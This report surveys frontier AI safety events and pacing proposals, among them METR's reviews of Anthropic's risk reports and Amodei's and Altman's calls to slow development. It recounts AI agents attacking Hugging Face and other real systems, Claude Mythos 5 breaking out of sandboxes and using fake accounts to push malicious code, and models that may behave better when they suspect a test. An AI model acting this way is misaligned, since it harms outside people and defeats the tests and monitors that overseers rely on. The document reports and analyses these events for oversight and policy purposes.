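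One of METR's investigators was more worried, and in Planned Obsolescence's *The Hugging Face attack surprised me* called the attack a major warning shot that "might be the last one we get". A more capable system might behave the same way but hide the evidence better, or pursue a goal that does far more damage. Much of the attack ended because the agents stopped for a reason METR could not identify, and a company cannot count on that happening again. Anthropic's Dario Amodei later cited the incident in the debate over slowing frontier development.

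The hopeful reading depends on companies acting on small incidents before a large one. OpenAI did make expensive changes after July, but it had missed the chance to act in May and June, before the agents broke into Hugging Face's production systems. Its framework also requires safeguards during development once a model reaches the Critical level. AI safety experts thought the attack showed that OpenAI's models had reached that level for cybersecurity, according to Platformer's *A big week for AI denialism*. If they were right, the models needed those safeguards before the test began.

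## What outside evaluators found at Anthropic

METR investigated OpenAI's agents after they attacked another company. At Anthropic, it assessed whether the company had good grounds for saying that its models were unlikely to cause a catastrophe. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) gave METR's answer on 20 October in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. They tended to agree with Anthropic, but not because the company's evidence had persuaded them.

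### What a risk report claims

A system card covers one model, while in a risk report a company assesses several together and argues for a conclusion about how dangerous they are. Anthropic published its second risk report on 14 August 2026, covering February to July. According to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a commentary for security specialists, the report is 186 pages long and rates four kinds of danger. Anthropic raised its risk rating for misalignment, in which a model acts on aims its developer did not intend, from "very low" to "low". It also raised its rating for known types of chemical and biological weapons after finding a gap in its filters that it had overlooked for eleven months.

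Anthropic makes eight claims in the misalignment section of its *Risk Report* (2026). It first argues that its models are unlikely to be good at doing harm in secret. It expects little harm from the misbehaviour it knows about, or from hidden faults that appear only in certain situations. It considers a severe hidden fault that affects a model in every situation "very unlikely". It thinks safeguards such as monitoring would probably stop a catastrophe in most of these cases, but are only "somewhat likely" to stop one caused by this last kind of fault. It also claims that it has considered the right dangers and that the risk of someone deliberately building a fault into a model is low.

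Anthropic gives four arguments for its judgement of "very unlikely". Its experience with earlier models and its alignment tests each lead it to say "unlikely", while two arguments about training support only "somewhat unlikely". Moderate arguments can add up to a strong one if they would fail for different reasons. But if models recognise tests and behave better in them, both the tests of the current models and the good results of earlier ones become weaker evidence. Anthropic lists this possibility among the limitations of its report, along with the chance that abilities change suddenly as models grow.

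Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Risk Report* highlights several awkward disclosures by Anthropic. Some agents with access to sensitive resources had run without monitoring or restrictions. Anthropic had also exposed models' written reasoning to grading during training, which can teach a model to write reasoning that looks good. This matters because monitors rely on that reasoning to catch misbehaviour. A company that only wanted to look safe would have left these problems out, so the disclosures are evidence of Anthropic's candour, though not of good practices.

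### METR's review

The three reviewers worked only from the internal version of the risk report and called their review "relatively lightweight". Their best guess was that the risk of a catastrophe from misaligned models was low as of July 2026. They attributed this mainly to the models' limited capabilities rather than to safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would have detected a higher risk.

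The reason for a low risk rating matters, as an example with invented numbers shows. If there is a 30% chance that a model is seriously misaligned, a 1% chance that it is capable enough to cause a catastrophe, and a 50% chance that the safeguards would fail to stop it, the risk is 0.3 × 0.01 × 0.5, or 0.15%. If the next model has a 50% chance of being that capable, the risk rises to 7.5%, fifty times as high, even though the company has trained and monitored both models equally well.

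The internal version also contained examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public. After reading them, Jurkovic and colleagues thought the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Anthropic can have good reasons to withhold such examples, since they might show how to evade a monitor. But in this case the public version gave readers too favourable an impression of the monitoring, and only outsiders who had read both versions could tell them that.

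METR had previously agreed with Anthropic's conclusions while doubting its evidence. In March, METR (2026) accepted that the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6 was very low, though it found several supporting claims weak and based some of its confidence on weeks of uneventful use. In May, METR reviewed Anthropic's argument that this model was very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research. Anthropic had relied partly on a survey of how people used the model, but METR found the sample too small and the questions too coarse, and noticed that Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no". METR agreed with the conclusion only because of later evidence, including its own tests and the lack of public reports that the model had automated any key field.

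Some of that reassurance came from weeks of uneventful use after Anthropic had released the model. A company doesn't have that evidence when it is deciding whether to release a model, and the evidence is weak when applied to a more capable successor.

The argument from limited capabilities is also getting weaker. Anthropic's best task-based tests of automated research can no longer measure further progress because models score too close to the maximum. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published on 5 November, agreed that catastrophic risk from the models of 15 July was low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

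Anthropic had the right to veto the October review or remove parts of it, but did neither. METR made minor changes to wording and method in response to Anthropic's comments, but did not change any of its conclusions. Five days before the review came out, Anthropic announced that it was giving METR far more access than these reviewers had.

### Better behaviour or better recognition of tests

Britain's AI Security Institute had seen clear misbehaviour by Claude Mythos 5 earlier in the year. The institute gave the model a capture-the-flag challenge with the cyber safeguards off and internet access deliberately on. The model was supposed to attack only a simulated network, but Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that in 9 of 43 runs it took unsanctioned actions that affected real people and organisations. In one run, it used fake accounts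 to press a real developer to approve malicious code, according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026).

Companies are sometimes slow to see such behaviour as a fault in the model. After incidents in which Claude attacked strangers' systems, Anthropic told Congress in a letter that the cause was a misconfiguration, not misaligned goals. According to Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, the company later retreated from this explanation, and its chief executive, Dario Amodei, conceded that it could have handled the matter better.

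The next generation did much better in tests. When Anthropic released Mythos 5.2 in November 2026, it rated the risk of unsafe high-stakes behaviour as low. It had tested whether the model would use outside credentials or files when placed in a weakened sandbox. Mythos 5.2 did so in 3.1% of scenarios, compared with 3.3% for Claude Opus 5.5 and 39% for Mythos 5, Help Net Security reported in *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026). A low rate can still matter when a company runs many agents. If 10,000 agents were each put in such a scenario, about 310 would leave the sandbox at this rate, and some 700 agents were enough to attack Hugging Face in July.

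Mythos 5.2 also said more often than other recent Claude models that it suspected it was being tested, which Anthropic says makes its real-world behaviour harder to predict. Britain's AI Security Institute reported in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) that in 96% of cases a pre-release version considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation. If a model behaves well because it suspects a test, its good results don't show how it behaves when it has no such suspicion.

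A little algebra shows how much this could matter. Let a be the share of test cases in which a model suspects a test. Let x be its rate of misbehaviour in those cases, and y its rate in the others. The tests measure only the average,

r = ax + (1 − a)y.

Suppose the model had also been suspicious in 96% of Anthropic's sandbox scenarios, and had never misbehaved when suspicious. The measured rate of 3.1% would then come entirely from the other 4% of scenarios, so y, the rate of misbehavior when the model is not suspicious, would be 0.031/0.04, or about 78%. If suspicion made no difference, y would be 3.1%, and the test result would be the same. The 96% and 3.1% figures come from different tests, so 78% is not an estimate of the model's true rate. It only illustrates that when a model is nearly always suspicious, its average rate of misbehavior tells us little about how it behaves when it is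 not.

The worst case is unlikely. A model can consider that it might be in a test without acting differently, and Anthropic's training may really have improved its behaviour. XenoSpectrum reported that Anthropic and the institute disagreed about whether models newer than Mythos 5 had behaved better because of better training or because they were aware of being evaluated. Running the same test more times would not settle this, but researchers could suppress the signals inside the model that represent being tested and see whether it behaves worse, or build tests from real work that the model can't tell apart from its ordinary tasks.

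### Evaluators inside the company

In September, Amodei (2026) promised in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that Anthropic would admit embedded evaluators, outsiders with lasting, employee-like access. This was the first step of a wider plan to slow AI development, and the only step Anthropic committed to taking alone. The evaluators would check whether the company kept its safety commitments, report incidents, and assess both its finished models and how it trains them. Evaluators present during training can see faults develop and ask staff about decisions while the staff still remember their reasons.

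Amodei's precedent is banking, where government supervisors sometimes work alongside a bank's own employees. American bank supervisors work for a public agency and have legal powers over the bank. Even so, the Federal Reserve's 2023 review of Silicon Valley Bank's collapse found that Fed supervisors had identified weaknesses but had not made the bank fix them quickly enough.

METR's evaluators have no such powers. In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) argued that it is not, because METR lacks staff, independence and any authority that Anthropic could not revoke. METR has disclosed that some of its employees have strong social ties to people at AI companies, and that it works in a shared research centre that also hosts some of those companies' staff. Gyges thought an accountant with comparable ties would probably have to withdraw from an audit. The strongest of these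 objections is the lack of authority, since METR can criticise a release but not stop it. The alleged lack of independence is harder to reconcile with METR's reviews, which have repeatedly criticised Anthropic's evidence in public.

On 15 October Anthropic announced that it had started giving METR employee-like access. Six METR employees received company equipment, a workspace and use of internal tools, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) also names SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture as evaluators, and mentions early talks with others, including Hugging Face. Irene Solaiman, Hugging Face's policy chief, cautioned that evaluators' expertise and repeatable tests matter in addition to access.

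Boero (2026) reported in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* that the new terms let METR publish its conclusions without a veto from Anthropic. But Anthropic can still require METR to remove certain sensitive findings. It soon used a similar right on METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), a study of how far AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. The evaluators could freely share their highest-level conclusions about risk, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence they found most informative. The company said it wanted to protect information that "could accelerate other AI developers".

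This is a reasonable motive, because publishing methods for speeding up AI research would shorten the time available for safety work everywhere. Withholding them also protects Anthropic's business, and outsiders can't tell which consideration decided a particular cut. METR was able to disclose that Anthropic had removed material and describe it in general terms. It also wrote that much of the removed evidence had several plausible interpretations, so readers have to trust METR's judgement where a second opinion would be most useful.

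A different problem is that Anthropic pays Accenture directly, although it says that pooled or government money would be better and that neither yet exists, according to Stanciuc's *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (2026). Accenture is also the largest user of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) says each company expects to invest at least $1 billion over five years. Anthropic's share is about $200 million a year, little more than one day of its third-quarter revenue. A shared fund would make evaluators less dependent on any one client. The American agency that supervises national banks is already funded similarly, through fees from all the banks.

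Anthropic's criteria rule out evaluators who hold its shares or depend on it financially. METR, which raised about $71 million in commitments in the six months before mid-August, seems to fit those criteria better than Accenture does. But there are no common standards yet for what embedded evaluators may see or how they should report it.

OpenAI has taken some useful steps toward outside evaluation. With Anthropic, Google and Meta, it took part in the pilot assessment behind METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), which examined the risk of AI agents going rogue inside the companies that built them. In October, METR reported that one of its employees and a colleague from Redwood Research had spent three weeks attacking OpenAI's internal monitoring system and found several new weaknesses. A METR employee had done similar work at Anthropic for three weeks in March. OpenAI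 has also signed the White House Accord, which asks for outside auditors or evaluators. But a three-week test of one system gives evaluators much less than lasting access to a whole company would.

### More time for tests, or less trust in them

If current tests give so little assurance, one response is to slow down and build better ones. Amodei argues that a pause made little sense in 2023, because models were then too weak to show the dangerous behaviour researchers needed to study. Today's models do show it, and he calls them an "almost endless gold mine of insight". A delay of a year or two could therefore be worthwhile now, though it would not have been then. Both Anthropic and OpenAI have already reported slowing reinforcement learning to improve safety.

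In the simple model of testing, which uses invented numbers, replacing weak tests with strong ones cut the expected cost from $500 million to $165 million. At $5 million a day, the developer could take up to 67 more days to improve its tests without spending more than it saved, and later models would benefit too. But the extra time is justified only if the developer has a good plan for using it.

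Cotra (2026), who worked on METR's Hugging Face investigation, argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that it is premature to talk of "verifying" companies' safety claims, because the claims are too vague to prove or disprove. Cotra proposes that evaluators act like scientists, looking for new evidence about whether AI systems could escape control and publishing as much of it as they can. Rival companies could then copy methods that work, outside scientists could challenge the conclusions, and everyone could see which evaluators were good. Anthropic's removals from the November assessment suggest that even a cooperative company may be far from allowing this.

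The opposite response is to stop letting these tests decide releases. Because the tests miss most faults, people who want faster releases can argue that failing one is a poor reason to withhold a useful model, and people who want more caution can argue that passing one is a poor reason to release it. Both have a point, but a failed test is much better evidence than a passed one. Mythos 5 attacked real people in 9 of 43 runs, so it plainly had a problem, whatever the test's weaknesses. The 3.1% for Mythos 5.2 may reflect good character, suspicion that it was being tested, or both. A sensible rule for now would let a bad result on a behaviour test block a release without letting a good result justify one.

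A developer that follows this rule needs another justification for releasing a model. It could rely on strict containment and a staged release, or on evidence that the model is not capable enough to cause a catastrophe. METR based its own judgement in October mainly on limited capabilities. If the next models are more capable and the behaviour tests are no better, METR could not honestly reach the same conclusion for the same reason.

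## The call to slow frontier development

If safety tests cannot keep up with AI models, developers could slow development until the tests catch up. In 2023 almost no head of a leading AI company would agree to that. By September 2026 the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI had all publicly endorsed it, but two of those companies continued to release stronger models over the next ten weeks.

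### The pause letter of 2023

In March 2023, eight days after OpenAI released GPT-4, the Future of Life Institute published an open letter called *Pause Giant AI Experiments*. It asked every AI laboratory to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months, and asked governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories refused. More than 30,000 people signed, including Elon Musk and the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio. No leading developer paused, and Musk started his own AI company that year.

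Amodei still thinks slowing down "made little sense back then", because nobody had a good answer for what to do with the extra time. He says that slowing down to study the alignment of such weak models would have been like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria.

Amodei's objection is a little unfair to the letter, which did have a plan for the six months. Companies and outside experts would write shared safety protocols, and independent auditors would check that everyone followed them. That work doesn't require a dangerous model to study, so the objection is weaker against a pause for building institutions than against a pause for research. More than three years after the letter, embedded evaluators still had no common standards to work to.

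### The employees' letter

The idea came back in July 2026, a week after OpenAI disclosed that its agents had attacked Hugging Face, when AI staff signed a letter asking the US for a way to pace AI. Stan (2026) reported 1,134 signatures on 28 July in *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI*, and the letter's website, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), later listed 1,171. The signatories included the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI, Google DeepMind's chief strategy officer, and several of Anthropic's founders, among them Amodei.

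The letter warns that the leading companies may be close to automating AI research, and that each company and country is under intense pressure not to slow down alone. It asks the US government to support an international effort to develop the "technical and governance tools" for pacing AI development, but doesn't say when anyone should slow down. Headlines such as *Employees at the world's biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown* (2026), on a CNN story carried by ABC7, went further than the letter. Its modest wording probably helped attract signatures from people who disagree about how urgent a slowdown is.

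OpenAI and Anthropic both welcomed the letter. Sam Altman said in a podcast interview that week that the industry might have to pace development "to give ourselves enough time for society to harden". John Schulman, an OpenAI co-founder now at the AI company Thinking Machines, signed the letter but added that he would like companies to start designing such mechanisms before the government got involved.

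### Amodei's three steps

Amodei went further on 12 September in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, where he gave two reasons for changing his mind. The first was that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer, mainly because it was helping to build its own next generation. The second was the Hugging Face attack. He argued that a swarm of agents with the same faults but greater abilities could have caused catastrophic damage, and worried that within 6 to 12 months such a swarm might take over the entire internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers. That window opens in March 2027, so it is too early to know whether he was right.

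By pacing he means taking enough time to align and safeguard each model, and for outsiders to confirm that this has happened. Training would continue. His plan has three steps:

- Every frontier company admits embedded evaluators. Anthropic committed itself to this and asked governments to require it of the others.
- Companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of progress. Rivals who jointly slow down a product may break competition law, so Amodei wants an antitrust waiver, according to Constantin (2026), in *Sam Altman backs Dario Amodei's call to slow down*.
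- Democratic governments try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones, above all China.

The other two steps were requests, and if nobody granted them, the essay left Anthropic free to carry on at full speed.

Amodei ranked possible agreements with China by difficulty. The easiest would ban narrow and obviously dangerous uses, such as making biological weapons. A harder one would have both sides test their models before release, perhaps through a global standards body. A speed limit on recursive self-improvement would be harder still.

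### What the others endorsed, and what they released

Musk wrote "Dario is right" within hours. Berkowitz (2026), in *Anthropic, OpenAI CEOs call for slowdown in AI development*, notes that Anthropic is a major customer for Musk's data centre capacity. Altman agreed and said OpenAI would also give outside evaluators access. *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026), an Associated Press story carried by ABC News, reports that he welcomed the idea of a federal framework but saw no need to wait for a law or an antitrust exemption. According to Deccan Chronicle's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman Voices Support for 'Pacing' AI Development* (2026), he said the shift to safety would have a cost but would be worth it. Parekh (2026), who writes a newsletter on AI, says Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Satya Nadella of Microsoft also agreed within hours. Jensen Huang, whose company Nvidia sells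 the chips that frontier developers train on, disagreed.

OpenAI paused the training and evaluation of its most capable model in September, which set it back against competitors, according to a TechCrunch report relayed by the Chinese news site Ifeng (凤凰网, 2026). It disclosed the pause only on 30 November. The pause followed a series of safety incidents. In one, an agent on a search exercise found a gap in OpenAI's internet restrictions, reached a public chatbot service and caused a leak of users' images. Others involved unauthorised access to government websites. Pausing after such incidents is sensible, but it differs from the planned pacing that Altman had just endorsed.

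OpenAI also put off its share offering until at least 2027 while it continued its safety work. In October Altman explained to employees three proposals for pacing development that the industry had discussed. The Information's *OpenAI's 'Pacing 2.0' Problem* predicted that it would be difficult to get every frontier developer to agree on one proposal. Google, Musk's xAI, Anthropic and OpenAI signed the White House Accord at the end of September, but it doesn't limit the speed of development.

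AI companies kept releasing models after the industry agreed to slow down, so the slowdown would have been hard for customers to notice. OpenAI published the system card for GPT-6.1 Terra on 26 October. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 on 9 November, and OpenAI released its new flagship, GPT-6.2 Astra, on 17 November. Similarly, OpenAI had said earlier, in August, that it would slow development of Astra because of cybersecurity concerns, and it then published the GPT-6 Astra system card on 3 September.

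Release dates are an imperfect test, however, because a company makes most of the decisions behind a model months before launching it. The autumn releases probably reflect the companies' plans in the spring and summer more than their response to the essay. The companies' decisions about models they have not yet trained are better evidence, and the first such evidence came on 30 November.

### Part 2

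*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) announced that Anthropic had delayed the start of pre-training for its next model from November to January at the earliest. Amodei said no incident had prompted the delay. The company wanted time to improve the model's alignment and the security of its weights, and would wait longer if it was not satisfied by January.

He described two other delays, which some news reports merged with the first. Anthropic had paused the general release of new frontier models until it improved its misuse classifiers, the filters that detect harmful requests. It had also limited its employees' use of one frontier model while it strengthened monitoring. CyberScoop's *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (2026) quotes him calling such delays "costly". Since Anthropic had launched Fable 5.2 three weeks earlier, the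 pause on releases either began after that launch or covered other models.

Anthropic also moved technical staff from teams that make models more capable to work on alignment, security and safeguards. *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) reports that dozens had already moved and more than 100 others, including several senior leaders, were following. These moves may matter more than the dates, because a delay in which everyone continues with the same work adds little safety.

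The essay also sets out five principles for a federal law. The table compares them with what Anthropic has done on its own.

| Subject | What Anthropic does or promises | What Amodei asks the law to require |
|---|---|---|
| Risk assessment | A risk report every three to six months | An assessment whenever a company starts training a new frontier model or using it internally, and disclosure of serious incidents |
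| Testing | Delays launches on its own judgement | Mandatory tests, with government power to block releases, training and internal use |
| Embedded evaluators | Has admitted METR and others | The same access at every frontier company |
| Recursive self-improvement | A 14-day wait before a new model helps to improve later ones | A wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days at first |
| Pace of the frontier | One pre-training run delayed by at least six weeks | No training or deployment above set capability levels without matching safeguards |

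The last column contains only requests. The middle column is firmer but still voluntary, and Parekh reports that Amodei describes the new steps as experiments, not permanent commitments. In February, Anthropic dropped a more explicit promise, its commitment to pause.

The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI* (2026), a Reuters story, attributed the gap between 14 and 60 days to the pressure on AI companies to balance safety with investors' demands. Investors did not seem to mind the announcement, and Anthropic's shares rose by 7 or 8% that morning. One morning's trading is weak evidence, however. Rojas's *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (2026) pointed out that the current models stayed on sale. Any lost revenue would therefore come later. Still, the rise makes it harder for executives to claim that shareholders would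 never tolerate a delay.

Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, published an essay a few hours after Amodei's. They proposed a limit on how far AI may exceed human intelligence, which the industry would raise as its confidence in safety grew. A company would have to show suitable safeguards each time its models crossed a capability threshold. They argued that even a perfectly aligned AI could escape human control if it were far beyond human understanding. *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026) describes the proposal as a limit for AI laboratories to agree among themselves. Ifeng noted that the essay was less detailed than Amodei's and gave government no role.

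Any such limit needs a measure of intelligence. OpenAI suggested perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text. A perplexity of four means that the model is, on average, as unsure of the next word fragment as if it were choosing among four equally likely ones, so a lower figure is better. Perplexity can still show improvement after exam scores have reached their maximum. But Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, conceded that it is hard to compare between laboratories and misses much of what a model gains by reasoning before it answers. A company could therefore stay within a perplexity limit and still build a much more capable system. OpenAI's published figures also came from its own internal code, so outsiders cannot check them.

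Amodei's requests now depend on Congress, where Democrats take control of both chambers in January. *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* (Stanton, 2026) reports that Steven Cohen of Columbia University expected the President to veto any AI regulation, while Shobita Parthasarathy of the University of Michigan thought some Republicans might now be willing to work on a safety law.

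### Would slowing down hand the lead to China?

President Trump has become more willing to acknowledge AI risk over the autumn, but his view of regulation has hardly changed. Two days after Amodei's first essay, he called fears of AI destroying humanity a "hoax" (Associated Press, 2026, *Trump calls AI risks a 'hoax'*). In early November he told reporters "I don't mind guardrails", provided they did not leave the United States far behind China (Reuters, 2026, *Trump says AI risks can be managed*). On 19 November he told foreign leaders that AI's "bad elements" needed careful management but that "we oppose any form of robust regulation" (Bloomberg, 2026, *Trump warns against robust regulations*). He has also taken steps towards a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents, which Amodei applauds.

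Amodei responds to the worry about China by arguing that slowing from "extremely fast" to "only somewhat fast" gives up little strategic advantage and may greatly improve safety. He compares this to Cold War treaties that capped the number of missiles and left each side with its deterrent. The comparison fits an agreement that both countries keep, but the President and his allies are worried about a slowdown that only America observes, which could give up more of that advantage.

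If Chinese developers do not slow down, American developers can delay reaching a dangerous level of capability by at most the length of their lead before China gets there first. This limit is the same whether they stop completely for a while or work a little more slowly throughout. According to Parekh, Amodei puts the American lead at rarely more than six to twelve months. A six-week delay across the whole American industry would use up between about an eighth and a quarter of that lead, while the "extra year or two" that Amodei hopes to gain would use up all of it.

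Amodei also wants to slow China. He wants strong export controls on chips and chip-making equipment, a block on Chinese use of foreign data centres, tighter security for model weights, and a crackdown on distillation, in which a developer trains a model on a stronger model's answers. If X is 12 months, L is 9, and these measures cut Chinese progress to two thirds of its present speed, China would need 31.5 months, and America's room for delay would grow from 9 months to 19.5. These numbers are invented, but they show why Amodei treats export controls as part of a safety plan. But if chips get past the controls, or Chinese developers learn to do without the chips, America would lose its lead by slowing down alone for a year or two.

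His case is also stronger to the extent that Chinese developers progress by copying American models, because a slower American frontier gives them less to copy. Nobody has a good estimate of how large this effect is.

### Should the leading company set the pace?

Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, accepts that Amodei believes what he writes, but objects that Anthropic was winning the race when Amodei, its chief executive, proposed slowing it down. He argues that all of Amodei's proposals would benefit the company, and that it can revise them whenever they get in its way. He also notes that Amodei was not worried enough to delay selling shares. Karpf would rather see the Federal Trade Commission, America's consumer protection and competition regulator, hold the industry liable for the harm its products cause.

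Karpf is especially doubtful about embedded evaluators whom no government requires or protects. He argues that if they earn a fifth of what the company's staff at the next desk earn, they will eventually apply for jobs at the company. He compares the arrangement to Arthur Andersen's audits of the energy company Enron before Enron collapsed. The venture capitalist Chamath Palihapitiya, whom Berkowitz quotes, accused Amodei of making the case to "concentrate enormous technological and economic power with Anthropic".

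Some of this criticism was unfair even in September. On the day of the first essay, Anthropic's policy chief, Sarah Heck, called for a national testing law with the power to block unsafe models. Part 2 states more explicitly that "no one should trust self-regulation by large tech companies as a complete solution". Amodei would let officials stop Anthropic's own training runs and would keep the company liable in court even when it had obeyed the rules. He also asks for a waiting period at least four times as long as the one Anthropic has adopted, which suggests that the company wants more than to make its existing practices compulsory.

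Suspicion about motives is still reasonable. A rule that requires safeguards to match each rise in capability will probably be easiest to meet for companies that already have large safety teams, such as Anthropic. A slower race can be a good idea even if it benefits the leader, but the leader's interest in it is a reason for someone else to write the thresholds and decide when a company has met them.

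### Slowing down or stopping

Other critics think Amodei asks for far too little. On the day Anthropic's shares began trading, more than 100 protesters gathered outside its headquarters to demand a ban on recursive self-improvement. The speakers included Jacob Coxon, an Anthropic researcher whose resignation over safety had made headlines in September.

Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, calculates that if an unstoppable AI is six generations of Claude away, a 14-day wait for each generation adds up to 84 days. He believes that anyone on track to destroy the world has a duty to stop, whatever competitors do. Supporters call this position SURA, for "Stop Unilaterally and Raise Awareness". Amodei considers a stop infeasible and undesirable because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first and people would lose the benefits.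 He adds that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that safe AI was impossible to build.

The two disagree mainly about what would happen after Anthropic stopped. The world would lose a fairly cautious developer and gain very little time if rivals simply continued, but it might gain a great deal if the shock led governments to intervene. There is no precedent for either outcome.

Amodei defends staying ahead with what he calls a "race to the top", in which a successful company adopts good practices and its rivals copy them to compete for staff and customers. Two events in autumn 2026 fit this account. Altman matched the promise on evaluators within hours, and OpenAI published its own proposal on the day of Part 2. But Amodei admits that being ahead also speeds up the whole field, and he concedes in a footnote that the strategy still works, though less powerfully, for a company that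 isn't the leader. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026) uses this concession to argue that if Anthropic can set an example from second place, it has less reason to push the frontier forward, particularly if its example is still woefully inadequate, as Mowshowitz thinks it is. Amodei's essay has no strong answer to this beyond the claim that a leader has more influence on its rivals.

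The AI Futures Project, a research group that forecasts AI development, supports much of Part 2 but thinks a domestic slowdown cannot make the risk very small. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, argues that making the risk very small would take many years, far longer than America's lead, and so probably requires an international agreement. The group favors pausing AI research and development as soon as possible, partly to show China that America is serious, and then trying very hard to negotiate a treaty. If that failed and China raced on, the group would favor America resuming development as slowly as it could without losing.

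An earlier post, AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier*, allowed that domestic regulation might sensibly come before an international deal, so the group and Amodei could support the same first law, though they differ on what it should contain. Amodei prefers to block training or deployment when safeguards lag behind capability, because this rewards companies for making safety progress. Lifland would rather cap the computing power that companies may use for AI research. Given the state of the science, he expects officials to face disputed judgement calls when deciding whether a particular model is safe. METR's reviews of Anthropic support this view. If expert evaluators with unusual access cannot confidently rule out misalignment, an agency will struggle to determine when safeguards match a model's abilities. Computing power is easier to measure, but a cap on it does not reward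 careful developers.

### How much safety would a year or two buy?

Lifland estimates how much delay each measure would produce. In the group's model, Anthropic's 14-day wait, if applied throughout the period of rapid self-improvement, would postpone the full automation of AI research by about two weeks. A legal wait of 60 to 90 days would postpone it by about two months. The six-week delay in pre-training would postpone dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, because research continues in the meantime and the later run can benefit from it. Lifland thinks the last figure is slightly too low. All these figures are medians from a model with very wide uncertainty, and they rest on guesses about how AI research will work once AI does most of it. Even so, the six-week delay in pre-training would clearly postpone dangerous capabilities by less than six weeks.

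Whether a delay is worthwhile depends on how quickly safety research reduces the danger. Suppose, for illustration, that the chance of a disaster is 10% with no delay, and that research halves it either every year or every five years.

| Delay gained | Chance of disaster if research halves it every year | If every five years |
|---|---|---|
| 3 days | 9.9% | 10.0% |
| 2 weeks | 9.7% | 9.9% |
| 2 months | 8.9% | 9.8% |
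| 1 year | 5.0% | 8.7% |
| 2 years | 2.5% | 7.6% |

Amodei's belief that a year or two could "greatly reduce" the risk roughly matches the middle column. Lifland's view is closer to the last column, since he doubts that researchers are just a year or two from knowing with high confidence how to align superintelligent AI. On either view, the measures Anthropic has adopted do little by themselves. They are useful mostly as practice and because they make it easier to ask others to follow.

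Several events of 2026 suggest that safety work can progress quickly once a company prioritizes it. OpenAI estimated that monitors it already had would have caught its agents before they broke into Hugging Face. Anthropic found and fixed over 18,000 security issues in its own systems. Within five months, it also sharply reduced how often its Mythos models misbehaved in a weakened sandbox.

These are mostly repairs to known faults, but undetected faults are the hardest problem. Because models like Mythos 5.2 often identify a situation as a possible test, a company could spend an extra year lowering such a rate without learning whether its model was safe. The security figure has a different weakness, because a count of 18,000 issues doesn't show how serious they were.

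Parekh reports that Anthropic's own models did much of the work of finding those issues. This complicates the case for delay, because if capable models are among the best tools for safety research, delaying the next one also delays some of that research. Anthropic's waiting period accounts for this by restricting a new model only from research that makes later models more capable, so it can be used for safety and security work immediately. A complete pause on training would give safety researchers more time, but they wouldn't get better models to work with.

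Slowing down may also delay progress less than it seems to. *The Accelerationist Case for Frontier Pacing* (Rao, 2026) argues for pacing to people who want faster progress, under the motto "Slow AI is smooth AI, smooth AI is fast AI". OpenAI's year offers some support. It had to halt training after the July attack and again in September after further incidents, while Anthropic chose the date of its own delay and could plan around it. Nick Reese, a former technology policy director at the Department of Homeland Security, told the Associated Press that AI companies could measure success as airlines do, by arriving on time without a crash.

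But OpenAI still launched flagship models in September and November, so customers could see little sign that its accidents had set it back. Until accidents set a company back more visibly, one that cares only about speed has little reason to take Rao's advice. Amodei has to base his case on the harm that an accident does to other people, and on a research plan that can use the time. The first test comes in January, when Anthropic has to decide whether six weeks were enough.

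## Proposals for a testing body and a minimum test period

Three proposals from the second half of 2026 would give developers less control over how long to test a model. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, wants a standards body to test new models before release. A bill in Congress, the FRONTIER Act, would make the largest developers hire licensed inspectors. Anna Wang, writing on the AI Alignment Forum, wants companies to wait a fixed number of days before deploying a new model internally.

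### A standards body paid for by the industry

Hassabis published his plan on 14 July 2026 in *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*. He modeled the proposed body on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private organization that polices American stockbrokers. The brokers fund it, and a government agency, the Securities and Exchange Commission, supervises it. AI companies would likewise provide most of the new body's funding, which it would need to hire top researchers and buy a great deal of computing power. According to Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* (2026), he wants independent experts to hold most of its board seats, alongside people from industry, government and the open-source community.

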